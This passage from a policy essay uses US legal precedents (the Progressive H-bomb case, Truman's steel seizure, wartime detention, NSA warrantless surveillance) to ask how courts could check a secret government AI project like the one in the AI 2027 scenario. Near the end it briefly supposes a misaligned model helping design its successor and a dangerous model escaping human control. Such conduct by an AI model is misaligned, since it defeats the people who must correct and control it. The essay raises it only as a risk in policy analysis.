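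Warren also had to decide whether the article revealed anything new. The magazine argued that any diligent reader could find it all in public sources. Hans Bethe, a physicist who had worked on the bomb, swore that the design was neither in the public literature nor known outside the weapons programs. Warren sided with Bethe. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a hydrogen bomb sooner, though it would not let someone build one in a basement, since that takes a large industry and many scientists. He wrote that there are periods in history when "time itself may be very important".

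The judge relied mainly on what he called the "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would seriously injure freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that mistake, whereas wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all". He compared the article to wartime news of troop movements, which the Supreme Court had said in 1931 a government could suppress. He also saw no reason why the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.

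This argument is hard to limit because Warren never said how likely the catastrophe had to be, and if the possible harm is everyone's death, even a small probability can outweigh almost any right. A government lawyer could make the same argument about a paper on training advanced AI. The Federation of American Scientists had told Warren that other technologies, such as genetic engineering, might raise the same conflict. It suggested that the two sides settle out of court, and Warren offered them a panel of mediators, but they didn't reach an agreement.

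The argument also assumes that silencing one magazine would keep the information from spreading. According to an affidavit in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, a collection of papers from the case, the basic secret took up eleven lines of Morland's manuscript. In a talk that Minnesota Public Radio (MPR) archived in June 1979, the magazine's editor, Erwin Knoll, said a *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter had written a similar article after a week in public libraries. Knoll added that the court's order barred him from saying whether the reporter had got it right.

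In September another Madison newspaper printed a long letter on the subject by Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on nuclear weapons. The government dropped the case the next day, and *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The magazine had been under court order for six months and 19 days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*.

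The case ended before the appeals court ruled, so no higher court has decided whether the government can stop people from publishing ideas they worked out for themselves. The born-secret rule is still law. The government used it to delay the article by half a year, but the lawsuit drew far more attention to the article than a small political magazine could have attracted by itself.

### Could AI research become secret in the same way?

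Under the Atomic Energy Act, if a company's AI model worked out how to design a nuclear warhead, that information would arguably be Restricted Data as soon as the model produced it. The act does not cover research on AI itself, such as how to train a more capable model.

The executive order on classification that President Obama issued in 2009 lets the government classify AI research only if the government owns, produces, commissions or controls it. A company's independent discoveries fall outside the order until the company signs a contract with the government, as OpenBrain does in AI 2027.

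The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 goes further, because it can impose secrecy on people who have never worked for the government. The patent office shows defense agencies any applications that might affect national security. If an agency concludes that disclosure would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed repeatedly, and several thousand are in force. During a national emergency declared by the president, an order can continue until six months after the emergency ends. An inventor who disobeys can lose the patent and spend up to two years in prison. The inventor can appeal to the secretary of commerce and claim compensation.

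The government has used the act against computing research. In 1978 the patent office imposed a secrecy order on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It lifted the order within months, after Davida and his university protested publicly.

But the process starts with a patent application, so it does not cover a training method that a company keeps as a trade secret. The act affects people who want to disclose an invention in return for a patent, and leading AI companies already have commercial reasons not to disclose their best methods.

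Congress could instead pass a new law that made certain AI research born secret. Defining that research would be harder than defining the design of a bomb, because nuclear weapons have few civilian uses, while the methods behind a dangerous AI model may also improve search engines and medical software. A narrow definition would miss some dangerous research, and a broad one would make much of the industry's ordinary work a potential crime. The law would also face First Amendment challenges, since a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the Constitution protects computer code as speech. Warren's opinion would help the government because he wrote that the danger would have justified his injunction even without a statute, though other courts don't have to follow him.

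The larger difference is who holds the knowledge. In 1946 Congress imposed secrecy on work that the government had paid for and mostly controlled. Private companies developed modern AI, their employees move between rivals and across borders, and thousands of published papers describe how the models work. A law passed now could restrict new results but could not take back what people already know.

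Some parts of AI would still be easier to protect than the hydrogen bomb's basic idea. The numbers that make up a trained model fill enormous files, and nobody can reconstruct them from published sources. A secrecy law might therefore protect the models reasonably well but fail to contain the methods for building them.

Private ownership also makes it harder to keep Congress completely uninformed. In 1943 the War Department decided what Truman's committee could see. Today an AI company's executives, a rival or a disgruntled engineer could tell Congress about the project, unless a contract or a secrecy order forbade it. But executives whose company was benefiting from the project would have little reason to do so.

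The people most likely to challenge secrecy would be those who wanted to publish, such as academics, former employees and companies that release their models openly. They would have standing, because the government would be threatening them with an order or a prosecution. But they might have to stay silent during the case, as Morland did for more than six months. In AI 2027, Congress has at most half that long to act.

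## The seizure of the steel mills in 1952

On April 8, 1952, President Harry Truman announced on radio and television that the government was taking over most of the country's steel mills. Fifty-five days later, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952) that he had no power to do it, and he gave the mills back. This is probably the best precedent for critics who expect real institutions to resist a government takeover of AI.

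### From the order to the ruling

The United States had been fighting in Korea for almost two years. Steel companies were making large profits, but their workers hadn't had a raise since 1950, and the union threatened to strike when its contracts ran out at the end of 1951. Truman sent the dispute to the Wage Stabilization Board, an agency that limited wartime pay increases, and the union agreed to wait. In March 1952 the board proposed a raise of 26 cents an hour. The companies refused to pay it unless the government let them charge $12 more for a ton of steel. Truman's advisers warned that a strike would endanger supplies of ammunition and the production of atomic weapons. Hours before the strike was due to start, he ordered Charles Sawyer, the secretary of commerce, to seize the mills.

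Little changed inside the mills. Each company's president stayed on as manager for the government. The owners' immediate worry was that Sawyer would grant the raise while he was in charge.

Korman's primer on the case, *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, recounts that the steel companies' lawyers were at a judge's house asking for a court order 27 minutes after Truman stopped speaking. The next day a second judge, Alexander Holtzoff, refused to block the seizure because he was reluctant to nullify a president's act and thought the threat of immediate harm too remote. In the *Progressive* case, the government got an emergency order within a day of suing, whereas the steel companies got an equally fast hearing but no order.

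The steel companies then asked Judge David Pine for an early trial. The Justice Department said it needed time to prepare, so Pine advised the companies to seek a preliminary injunction instead. At the hearing, the government's lawyer, Holmes Baldridge, told Pine that the courts could not restrain the president and that only elections and impeachment limited his power in an emergency. Pine said this sounded like an argument for expediency. Baldridge replied that it was "expediency backed by power", which dismayed the administration he was defending.

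Pine ruled for the companies on April 29, three weeks after the seizure, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (*Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*, 1952). He found no authority for the seizure in the Constitution or any statute. The government had argued that judges cannot give orders to a president, but Pine pointed out that the companies had sued Sawyer rather than the president. He also thought that a strike, "with all its awful results", would harm the public less than a court's acceptance of unlimited executive power.

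The steelworkers walked out immediately. The next day the appeals court suspended Pine's injunction by a vote of 5 to 4, and the union soon called off the strike at Truman's request. The Supreme Court took the case on May 3 without waiting for the appeals court to decide it, heard arguments on May 12 and 13, and ruled on June 2.

Pine's injunction therefore never returned the mills to their owners. The government held them for the full 55 days, although the Supreme Court barred it from raising wages while the case was pending. Judges could similarly leave seized data centers under government control for a few weeks but forbid anyone to train new models on them.

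The ruling led to another strike by the steelworkers, which began on June 2 and lasted seven weeks. It reduced steel output by 21 million tons and armaments production by a third. The general commanding American ground forces in Korea later reported that his troops had been short of ammunition that summer and fall. The Court had ruled against Truman even though he was at least partly right about the danger.

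### Why it took only 55 days

Truman announced the seizure himself and attached a list of the companies to his order, so nobody had to discover the seizure or prove it had happened. The owners clearly had standing, and they could afford the 21 lawyers who appeared before Judge Pine.

The two sides also agreed on most of the facts. Government officials swore that a strike would damage the war effort, and the companies didn't contradict them. They disagreed about the law, which a judge can decide without months of exchanging documents and questioning witnesses. Pine wrote that no evidence produced at a trial could change his conclusion.

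After Pine's ruling, both sides asked the Supreme Court on May 2 for a final decision. Truman had good reason to expect a win. He or Franklin Roosevelt had appointed all nine justices, and Chief Justice Fred Vinson had privately advised him that the seizure would probably stand.

A lawsuit over an AI project could easily take longer if it depended on secret facts, such as what a model can do or how close China is to matching it. Companies that wanted a fast ruling might do best to copy the steel owners by accepting the government's account of the danger and arguing only that no law permits the government's response.

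Congress took no action in the same 55 days. Truman reported the seizure to Congress the next morning, wrote again on April 21, and said he would accept whatever it decided. After losing in court, he asked for a law that would let him seize the mills. Congress declined and instead passed a request that he use a statute he disliked.

The case is good evidence against Posner and Vermeule's view that courts intervene only after a crisis has passed. They could answer that Truman was an easy president to rule against, since his popularity had collapsed and Congress had never declared war in Korea. Earlier presidents had also seized many businesses without the Supreme Court directly testing their power to do so, as Vinson noted in his dissent. During the Second World War, for example, Roosevelt took over aircraft plants, a shipbuilder and the country's coal mines.

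### The laws Truman didn't use

Truman had several legal options, including the Taft-Hartley Act of 1947, which let him ask a judge to forbid the strike for 80 days while a board of inquiry studied the dispute. But he did not use the act, which Congress had passed over his veto. He blamed the companies for the crisis, and the union had already postponed its strike by 99 days.

Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, President Truman could have placed compulsory orders for steel that the armed forces needed, then seized any plant that failed to fill them. Justice Tom Clark observed that the government never explained why it hadn't tried this. He noted that during the First World War, officials had seized a Pennsylvania factory on the same day they served it with a compulsory order.

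In 1952, the Defense Production Act allowed the government to requisition equipment and condemn real estate, a power that has since lapsed. The government's lawyers called the Act's procedure "much too cumbersome" for the crisis. Truman could also have asked Congress for a special law before he acted, but he thought it would take too long.

These choices hurt him in court, and so did an earlier vote. While Congress was drafting Taft-Hartley, the House had voted more than three to one against letting presidents seize industries threatened by strikes. Justice Felix Frankfurter concluded that Congress had in effect told the president he could not seize plants and should ask for the power if he ever needed it.

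### Jackson's three categories

Justice Hugo Black reasoned in the Court's main opinion that only lawmakers could authorize taking private property to settle a labor dispute, and that commanding the armed forces did not give the president that power. But lawyers now rely more on a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who had been Roosevelt's attorney general. Presidents and judges still cite it, according to Teaching American History's *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*.

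Jackson argued that a president's power depends on what Congress has done about the subject. It is greatest when Congress has authorized the act, because the president then has his own powers and whatever Congress can delegate. For example, in 1944 Roosevelt seized the stores of Montgomery Ward, a retailer that had repeatedly defied wartime labor orders. An appeals court upheld the seizure because a 1943 statute allowed it.

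If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president is in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". Jackson's example was Abraham Lincoln, who suspended the right to challenge detention in court at the start of the Civil War. The Constitution allows this in a rebellion but doesn't clearly specify who may do it, and Congress approved Lincoln's action in 1863. Jackson thought such disputes depended more on events than on legal theory.

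A president has the least power when he acts against the will of Congress. A court can then uphold his action only if the Constitution gives him sole power over the matter. Justice Jackson put the steel seizure in this category because Congress had laid down three ways of handling such problems and Truman had used none of them. Roosevelt had kept within a limit set by Congress in 1940, when he wanted to send Britain some old destroyers and small torpedo boats. He sent the destroyers, which Congress had allowed him to dispose of, but kept the boats because a statute prohibited their transfer.

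The six justices in the majority did not all reject emergency power. Clark believed a president has extensive authority in a grave emergency if Congress has prescribed no procedure for it. Harold Burton left open what a president might do facing an imminent invasion. Frankfurter left open a short seizure that would end automatically unless Congress approved it. Counting the three dissenters, six justices either accepted some unwritten emergency power or declined to rule it out.

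### When silence counts as approval

The Supreme Court deferred much more to the executive in *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) than it had in the steel case. In November 1979 Iranian militants took the staff of the American embassy in Tehran hostage, and President Jimmy Carter declared an emergency and froze Iran's assets in the United States. To free the hostages, his government later agreed to return most of those assets and to move American companies' claims against Iran from US courts to an international tribunal. Dames & Moore, an engineering firm, had won a judgment against Iranian defendants that it could no longer collect. It sued the government in April 1981 and lost in the Supreme Court about nine weeks later, on July 2.

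Returning the assets was the easier question, because the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), a 1977 law on foreign property and transactions, authorized it. No statute authorized the president to suspend Americans' lawsuits, but Justice William Rehnquist, who had been Jackson's law clerk in 1952, inferred that Congress approved. He took IEEPA and an older law on hostages together as signs that Congress wanted presidents to have broad discretion in such crises. Congress had also known for generations that presidents settled citizens' claims against foreign countries, and had not stopped them.

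Congress was also silent during the steel seizure, but this did not help Truman because Congress had already refused to grant the power he claimed. In the Iranian case, the Court interpreted Congress's inaction in light of its long history of tolerating similar presidential actions.

Treating Congress's silence as consent is risky, since Congress may fail to act because it is busy or divided, or because its leaders want to avoid a difficult vote. It would be especially hard to justify for a secret AI project, because Congress can't consent to a practice it doesn't know about. But the decision has influential defenders. A lawyer in Reagan's White House strongly objected to a critic's description of it as an example of rule by acquiescence. The lawyer's memo, now at the Reagan Library, described the decision as an ordinary use of Jackson's method. The memo comes from the files of John Roberts,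 now the chief justice.

If a president seized a company's property today, its lawyers would rely on the steel case. They would emphasize that Congress has legislated about industrial seizures and that a foreign threat doesn't turn an American business into a matter of foreign policy. They could add that the Supreme Court refused to read an emergency statute as authorizing President Trump's tariffs. Government lawyers would cite *Dames & Moore*. They would present AI as a contest with China, point to statutes on related subjects, and argue that Congress could not have foreseen the exact emergency. The company would have a good reply, because *Dames & Moore* involved a foreign government's assets and American claimants had another place to seek their money.

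### Five AI companies and their data centers

In AI 2027, officials plan to order five AI companies to hand their data centers to a rival. If a president gave such an order, its legality could depend on what Congress had done beforehand.

Congress could pass a law letting the president requisition computing facilities in an emergency, assign them to another company and pay the owners. The president would then be acting with Congress's approval and would probably win in court. The owners could argue that the order didn't meet the law's conditions or that the transfer wasn't for public use, but courts interpret public use broadly. As with the Army's land at Hanford, most of the dispute would be about the price, and the dispute could last for years while a rival used the owners' machines.

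A more limited statute would leave more room for dispute. The seizure provision of the Selective Service Act is still law, so a president might order computing services for the military and take over a data center whose operator refused. But it isn't clear that computing counts as the "articles or materials" the provision covers. The provision also provides for the government to operate a seized plant through one of its own agencies, which makes it a poor basis for giving the plant to a competitor.

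The order would fall in the twilight zone only if Congress had never granted or refused a power like this and no existing law on industrial seizures applied. In that case, a judge might accept a two-week takeover to stop an AI-driven cyberattack, especially if the president had reported it to Congress and promised to return the machines. A permanent transfer meant to keep the country's lead over China would be much harder to defend.

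Finally, if Congress had considered a bill allowing the takeover and voted it down, the owners should win quickly. The order would be in Jackson's weakest category, and it would be harder to defend than Truman's, because Truman left the companies' managers in place and planned to return the mills.

Current law is harder to classify because Congress once let presidents requisition property under the Defense Production Act but then let that power lapse. Owners challenging a seizure would argue that Congress had refused the power, much as it did in the 1947 vote, while the government would argue that Congress had been silent, since letting a power expire does not forbid its use. The owners probably have the better argument, because in the steel case, too, Congress had granted a power in wartime and declined to make it permanent.

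The lack of a statute would also improve the owners' chances of getting an injunction. In 1952 the Supreme Court doubted that the companies could recover damages for a seizure that no law authorized, which was one reason to grant an injunction rather than make them wait for compensation. But an injunction might repair less now than it did then, when the owners got back the same mills they had lost. A rival that used five companies' computing power for 55 days could keep whatever it had trained, unless a judge had forbidden the training at the start.

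### If the owners agree

If all five companies accept the deal, probably no judge will hear the constitutional question. The president would not need the power to seize anything, because the companies would be selling or lending their property, and nobody with an obvious injury would be left to sue. Something similar happened in June 1941, when Roosevelt took over a strikebound aircraft plant in California. The union's national leaders approved, and Jackson later wrote that the owners' acquiescence amounted to "all but consent". No court ruled on whether the seizure was legal.

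The steel case also nearly ended without a Supreme Court ruling. On May 3, union leaders and steel executives meeting at the White House agreed in principle on a contract. During a break, they learned that the Court had taken the case and barred any wage increase until it ruled. The companies then stopped making concessions. If the two sides had signed that afternoon, Truman could have returned the mills, and the Court might have dismissed the case.

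Shareholders could still sue their directors for accepting too little, and customers could sue over broken contracts. Those cases would mostly be about money, and a judge could decide them without ruling on the president's powers. Congress could investigate, or refuse to pay if the deal needed public funds. Antitrust law might also make it harder to combine so much computing power in one company.

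But the president would need every owner to agree. If four accepted and one refused, that company could bring essentially the same case that the steelmakers won. If it won, it would get back only its own data centers, and the rival would keep the other four companies' machines.

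## Wartime detention from 1942 to the present

People the government detains as wartime enemies have usually done worse than the steel companies, which got their mills back in working order. By the time a court ruled for the detainees, if one ever did, officials had held them for years or flown them abroad. In one case, the government executed six prisoners before the Supreme Court had explained why this was legal. A detainee's main legal tool is a habeas corpus petition, which asks a judge to make the government justify the detention.

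### The German saboteurs

In June 1942 two German submarines landed eight men in New York and Florida with explosives for attacking factories and railroads. One of them, George Dasch, turned himself in to the FBI and helped it find the others. The FBI had all eight in custody by June 27.

The government first planned an ordinary trial. Fisher (2002), in *Military Tribunals*, explains why it chose a secret military one instead. Dasch wanted to tell a court how he had turned himself in, but the FBI's director had taken the credit for catching the men, and officials did not want to reveal how easily submarines had reached the coast. The men also hadn't sabotaged anything yet, so a civilian judge might have been able to imprison them for only two or three years, while a military commission could sentence them to death.

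On July 2 President Roosevelt created the commission and barred the men from every American court. He told his attorney general that he would not hand them over to a marshal "armed with a writ of habeas corpus". The Army colonels he had appointed to defend them went to court anyway. The Supreme Court interrupted its summer recess, heard nine hours of argument on July 29 and 30, and ruled unanimously on July 31 that the commission could proceed. The government executed six of the men on August 8. Roosevelt had reduced the sentences of Dasch and another man who had cooperated.

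The justices published their reasons on October 29, 82 days after the executions. The U.S. Supreme Court's full opinion in *Ex parte Quirin* (1942) rejected Roosevelt's attempt to exclude the courts. It held that the men could ask a judge whether the proclamation applied to them and whether the Constitution forbade their trial. The Court deferred to the president on almost everything else. The ruling had taken 29 days, less time than the steel case, but it gave the prisoners only a hearing.

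While drafting the opinion, the justices found that they disagreed about whether the commission's procedures followed the rules Congress had written for military justice. Chief Justice Harlan Stone worried in a memo that the Court had let the executions proceed without making clear that it had left this question open. The final opinion conceded that a majority could not agree on the grounds for rejecting the prisoners' argument. The six had already been executed, so the justices could not have helped them by changing their minds in September.

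After the FBI caught two more German agents in late 1944, a military commission tried them under a procedure that gave the president and the attorney general much smaller roles. Fisher attributes the change to disputes inside the administration, especially between the War and Justice Departments, rather than to the Court.

### The removal of Japanese Americans

On February 19, 1942, Roosevelt authorized the Army to exclude anyone it chose from military areas. The Army used this power to remove about 120,000 people of Japanese descent from the West Coast, roughly two-thirds of them American citizens, and the government confined most of them in camps. Congress supported the policy in March by making it a crime to disobey the Army's orders.

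Fred Korematsu, a welder in California, stayed behind, and police arrested him in May. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction 6 to 3 on December 18, 1944, 34 months after Roosevelt's order. Justice Hugo Black, who later wrote the main opinion in the steel case, accepted the Army's claim that it could not quickly separate loyal people from disloyal ones.

In his dissent, Robert Jackson doubted that judges could assess military decisions at all, and concluded that they should not approve them. He argued that a military order ends with the emergency, but a principle that a court has approved "lies about like a loaded weapon" for any later official who claims an urgent need.

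On the same day, the Court ruled unanimously for Mitsuye Endo, a California state employee who the government admitted was loyal. She had filed for habeas corpus in July 1942. Officials later offered to release her if she stayed away from the West Coast, but she refused and remained in a camp for more than a year, which allowed her case to continue. The justices held that no law or order allowed the government to detain a citizen it considered loyal, and so avoided the constitutional question.

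The Army had announced the end of the mass exclusion one day before the Supreme Court decided Endo's case. The cabinet had discussed ending it in May 1944, but Roosevelt waited until after the November election. Officials probably expected to lose the case, so the lawsuit may have hastened the end of a policy that was already losing support. The lawsuit could not give detainees back nearly three years of freedom, or the farms and shops that many families had sold at a loss. Congress apologized in 1988 and paid each survivor $20,000.

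The Court had also deferred to a factual claim that some government lawyers had reason to doubt. In 1983 a federal judge threw out Korematsu's conviction because the government had withheld intelligence reports contradicting the Army's account of the danger. Judges deciding whether China was two months from overtaking an American AI project would also depend on the executive branch for most of their evidence.

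### Guantánamo

President Bush modeled his military tribunals largely on Roosevelt's, and in 2002 the Pentagon's top lawyer cited *Quirin* to defend them. The first prisoners reached the naval base at Guantánamo Bay, Cuba, on January 11, 2002. The administration's lawyers had advised that American courts probably could not hear habeas petitions from prisoners held there.

In June 2004 the Supreme Court ruled that prisoners at Guantánamo Bay could file habeas petitions, because the habeas statute covered the base. Congress took away that right in December 2005. In June 2006 the Court ruled that the new law did not apply to pending cases and that Bush's tribunals were illegal. Congress then passed a second law in October 2006 that authorized new tribunals and ended the pending habeas cases too.

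The Court struck down that restriction on June 12, 2008, in *Boumediene v. Bush*. It held, 5 to 4, that the Constitution itself guaranteed habeas corpus at Guantánamo and that Congress had not provided an adequate substitute. The first prisoners had arrived six years and five months earlier.

This was the least deferential of the wartime detention rulings. Bush lost even though he had Congress's express approval by then, which in Jackson's scheme gives a president the most power. But he lost because the Constitution specifically protects habeas corpus, and it contains no similar protection against a reckless technology program.

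Five months later, a federal judge ordered the release of Lakhdar Boumediene and four other men because the evidence against them was too weak. Boumediene went to France in May 2009, after more than seven years in custody. Posner and Vermeule are right that the Supreme Court itself released nobody, but its ruling gave a lower court the power to order releases. About 500 of the roughly 780 men held at the base had already left before the *Boumediene* ruling, nearly all because the executive branch decided to transfer them.

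The ruling also left the government the option of holding prisoners elsewhere. In 2010 an appeals court held that foreign prisoners at the American airbase in Bagram, Afghanistan, could not use habeas corpus, partly because they were in a war zone.

### The flights to El Salvador

The Alien Enemies Act of 1798 lets a president detain and remove citizens of a hostile country during a declared war, or during an invasion or "predatory incursion" by a foreign government. Before 2025, presidents had used it three times, always in declared wars, according to MS NOW's *Supreme Court splits 5-4 to grant Trump emergency relief*. On March 14, 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation applying the act to Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang that he said was invading the United States at the direction of Venezuela's government. American intelligence agencies had rejected that claim, law professor Vladeck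 writes in *The End of the Alien Enemies Act Litigation?*

The White House kept the proclamation secret at first. *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, recounts that a few Venezuelans whom officials had moved to a Texas detention center managed to call their lawyers. The lawyers guessed that removals were coming and sued at 1:12 a.m. on March 15. That morning Chief Judge James Boasberg barred the removal of the five people named in the suit and scheduled a 5 p.m. hearing on whether to protect everyone else. The White House published the proclamation about an hour before the hearing.

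During the hearing, the government flew 252 Venezuelan men out of the country, 137 of whom belonged to the group the lawyers were trying to protect. Boasberg told the government to turn the planes around, and at 7:25 p.m. he issued a written order covering the whole group. The planes went on to El Salvador, which imprisoned the men for four months.

On April 7 the Supreme Court threw out Boasberg's orders by 5 to 4. The majority held that detainees had to file habeas petitions in Texas, where the government was holding them, rather than in Washington. But all nine justices agreed that the detainees could go to court, and the majority required the government to notify them early enough to file.

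The government tested this requirement within two weeks. According to Elrod (2026) in *W.M.M. v. Trump*, lawyers for Venezuelans held in northern Texas asked a district judge for an emergency order at 12:34 a.m. on April 18. By 3:02 p.m. they had no answer and went to the appeals court. They also applied to the Supreme Court that day. At 11:52 p.m. Texas time, the justices barred the government from removing anyone in the group under the Act.

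The courts acted quickly both times, but in March the lawyers had to guess that a secret proclamation existed, and the judge was still deciding whom to protect when the planes left. By April the lawyers knew which law the government was using and had a Supreme Court ruling to rely on. Vladeck finds no public sign that the government has removed anyone under the Act since March 15, 2025.

No court has yet settled whether the proclamation was legal. On September 2, 2025, a three-judge panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, ruled against Trump, according to WBHM's *Trump cannot use Alien Enemies Act to deport Venezuelan gang members*. The administration then asked all 17 of the court's judges to rehear the case instead of going straight to the Supreme Court, where Vladeck thinks it expected to lose. In *W.M.M. v. Trump*, one Fifth Circuit judge objected that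 a rehearing would take many months and that only the Supreme Court could settle the question.

The rehearing took almost a year, during which the government deported all three named plaintiffs under ordinary immigration law, as the Supreme Court had expressly allowed. On August 13, 2026, the appeals court dismissed the appeal as moot because no order could help the plaintiffs any longer. The September ruling had lost its force once the court agreed to rehear the case. Judge James Ho would have upheld the proclamation because he thinks judges must defer when a president declares an invasion. Lee Gelernt, a lawyer for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), told El Diario NY that the Supreme Court's injunction remains in force (*¿Qué significa que Corte deseche demanda contra Ley de Enemigos Extranjeros*, 2026). The ACLU has other suits pending.

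The men who were on the planes have a separate case. In June 2025 Boasberg found too little evidence that the United States still controlled their detention, largely because of a State Department official's sworn statement. In July El Salvador released all 252 to Venezuela in an exchange that also freed ten Americans and 80 Venezuelan political prisoners. In December, with more evidence, Boasberg found that the United States had controlled the detention, and ruled that the government had denied the 137 men a fair chance to contest their removal.

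In February 2026 he ordered the government to arrange and pay for some of them to return. The appeal, argued on September 25, is partly about what a court can still remedy. Boston 25 News' *Appeals court appears divided in case over Venezuelan migrants* (2026) reports that Judge A. Raymond Randolph suggested habeas corpus offers only release, which the men already have. Gelernt answered that sending them to the country they had fled was no remedy.

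Boasberg has also tried to find out whether officials deliberately ignored his orders, which could be criminal contempt. Appeals judges threw out his initial finding, and in November 2025 the full court voted 8 to 3 not to revive it. Bloomberg Government's *Contempt Probe Into Trump Deportations in Limbo Amid Court Fight* (2025) noted that he could still resume the inquiry, but in April 2026 three judges ordered him to stop. Lederman's *Chief Judge Boasberg’s Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove* (2026) argues that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to prevent judicial review and that the three judges effectively condoned it. The government maintains that it complied with his orders.

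The full appeals court reheard that dispute on September 29, and many of its judges seemed skeptical of the government, according to Boston 25 News' *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe*. Neither appeal appears to have produced a ruling by early December 2026, almost 21 months after the flights.

### Do late rulings bind the next president?

A pessimist can point out that courts approved the saboteurs' trial and Korematsu's conviction, and took more than six years to guarantee habeas corpus at Guantánamo. *Quirin* also helped a later president, Bush, whose lawyers used it almost 60 years afterward. *Korematsu* stood until 2018, when Chief Justice Roberts wrote that it had been "gravely wrong the day it was decided". His opinion upheld Trump's ban on travelers from several mostly Muslim countries, and dissenters compared the ruling to *Korematsu*.

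An optimist could argue that Congress and the courts helped people who came after the first detainees. In 1971 Congress prohibited imprisoning citizens unless an act of Congress authorizes it. President Obama, who took office seven months after *Boumediene*, sent no new prisoners to Guantánamo. The April 2025 rulings apparently stopped removals under the Alien Enemies Act without settling whether Trump had used it lawfully.

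Vladeck's analysis supports both readings. He calls the litigation "wildly successful" in practice for people who might otherwise have been removed under the Act. But the government avoided a binding ruling on the proclamation, so this president or a later one could use the theory again.

The record suggests that courts are better at stopping a president from repeating an action than at stopping it the first time. That helps detainees a great deal, because a detention policy usually affects new people every month. It would help much less with a misaligned AI if the first mistake left courts no chance to intervene afterward.

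### What would carry over to an AI project

An AI project could take steps as hard to reverse as an execution. If the government gave a model's files to an ally or a contractor, a judge could order everyone to delete their copies but might never know whether they had. If a misaligned model had already helped design its successor, as happens in AI 2027, shutting down the older model would not undo that work. Either step could take less time than the March 2025 hearing.

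The government could also make a lawsuit moot by finishing the work. If a company sued to stop a training run that ended before the appeal, the government would argue there was nothing left to stop. Courts make an exception for disputes that end too soon to be litigated and are likely to happen again to the same plaintiff, so a company facing a series of such runs might be able to continue its case.

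When time is short, judges often try to avoid the mistake that no later court could correct. This approach favored the detainees in April 2025, who stayed in custody during the case, so the delay did the government fairly little harm. In the *Progressive* case it favored the government, because a magazine can publish later but cannot take back a secret it has published. In an AI case, the plaintiffs would say that a dangerous model could escape human control, and the government would say that the country could permanently lose its lead because of a pause. A judge who believed both claims would risk irreversible harm with either ruling.

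Detention is easier to challenge in court than an AI project would be. Detainees have lost their liberty, so they clearly have standing to sue, and their friends or lawyers often notice that they are missing. A training run imprisons nobody, so its opponents would lack that clear claim to standing, and the people it endangers may not know that it exists. Targets of secret surveillance likewise may not know that they are being watched.

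Detainees also had a simple rule to enforce, that the government must warn them before it acts. Congress could write a similar rule for a national AI project, such as requiring it to give a court or committee 30 days' notice before training a much stronger model. Someone would still need the authority to enforce the rule, and a judge would need some basis for deciding whether the training was safe.

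## Warrantless surveillance after September 2001

On October 4, 2001, President George W. Bush secretly ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, to collect phone calls and emails inside the United States without a judge's approval. The order lasted 30 days, but he kept renewing it for more than five years. The program is probably the closest precedent for a secret government AI project because it was technical and continuous, needed help from private companies and relied mainly on the president's own claim of power.

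The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 (FISA) required the government to get a special court's approval for most intelligence wiretaps inside the country. NSA officials thought this was too slow for tracking terrorists who kept changing phones. A draft report by the NSA Office of the Inspector General (2009) puts the average wait at four to six weeks, or at least a day in an emergency. Bush could have asked Congress to change the law. The inspector general couldn't establish why early efforts to seek a change ended, but heard that officials feared a public debate would reveal the agency's methods. Congress amended other parts of FISA that same month in the Patriot Act, so it might well have agreed.

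### What the NSA collected

The NSA intercepted the content of phone calls and internet messages when one end was abroad and one party seemed to have links to terrorism. It also collected metadata in bulk, meaning records of who contacted whom and when, including those of huge numbers of Americans whom nobody suspected of anything. Analysts used these records to trace chains of contacts from a suspect's number. In December 1999, the Justice Department had told the NSA that FISA prohibited a more cautious form of this tracing, which would have hidden American phone numbers from the analysts.

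The agency began two days after Bush signed the order. Within a week it had cleared about 90 employees to work on the program. It also got $25 million from the director of central intelligence and ordered 50 computer servers, which arrived under police escort.

David Addington, Vice President Dick Cheney's lawyer, drafted the order. Michael Hayden, the NSA's director, was the only person from the agency who took part. The first version could have allowed the NSA to intercept calls between two people inside the United States. Hayden said the agency wouldn't do that, but the limit depended on his decision for four weeks, until a new version ruled out such interceptions in November.

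### The secret legal opinions

The inspectors general of the Justice Department, the Defense Department, the CIA, the NSA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence later investigated the program together. Their *Unclassified Report on the President's Surveillance Program* (2009) says that Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the order on the day he first heard of the program. The first legal opinion defending it came four weeks later.

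John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote that opinion. The White House had told no other lawyer in the office about the program, not even his boss, Jay Bybee. Yoo argued that FISA could not restrict the president's power to order warrantless searches to protect the country.

His opinion didn't mention the steel seizure case, in which the Supreme Court had rejected a wartime president's claim to act without Congress. It also left out a section of FISA that allows wiretaps without a court order for 15 days after Congress declares war. That section suggests that Congress had considered wartime surveillance and limited it, which would put the program in the category where Justice Jackson considered presidential power weakest. No colleague could see the opinion, though one who checked it would probably have noticed both omissions.

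The White House renewed the program about every 45 days, each time with a new assessment of the terrorist threat. Intelligence staff called these assessments "scary memos" and understood that the program was likely to continue if the memos described a threat. CIA lawyers reviewed the drafts and asked for more material if the case for renewal wasn't compelling. This process did little to test whether the emergency still justified the program, though the analysts insisted that the danger was real and may have been right. Officials running an AI project could easily write a similar memo every six weeks on how close China was to catching up.

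### What the NSA's inspector general could see

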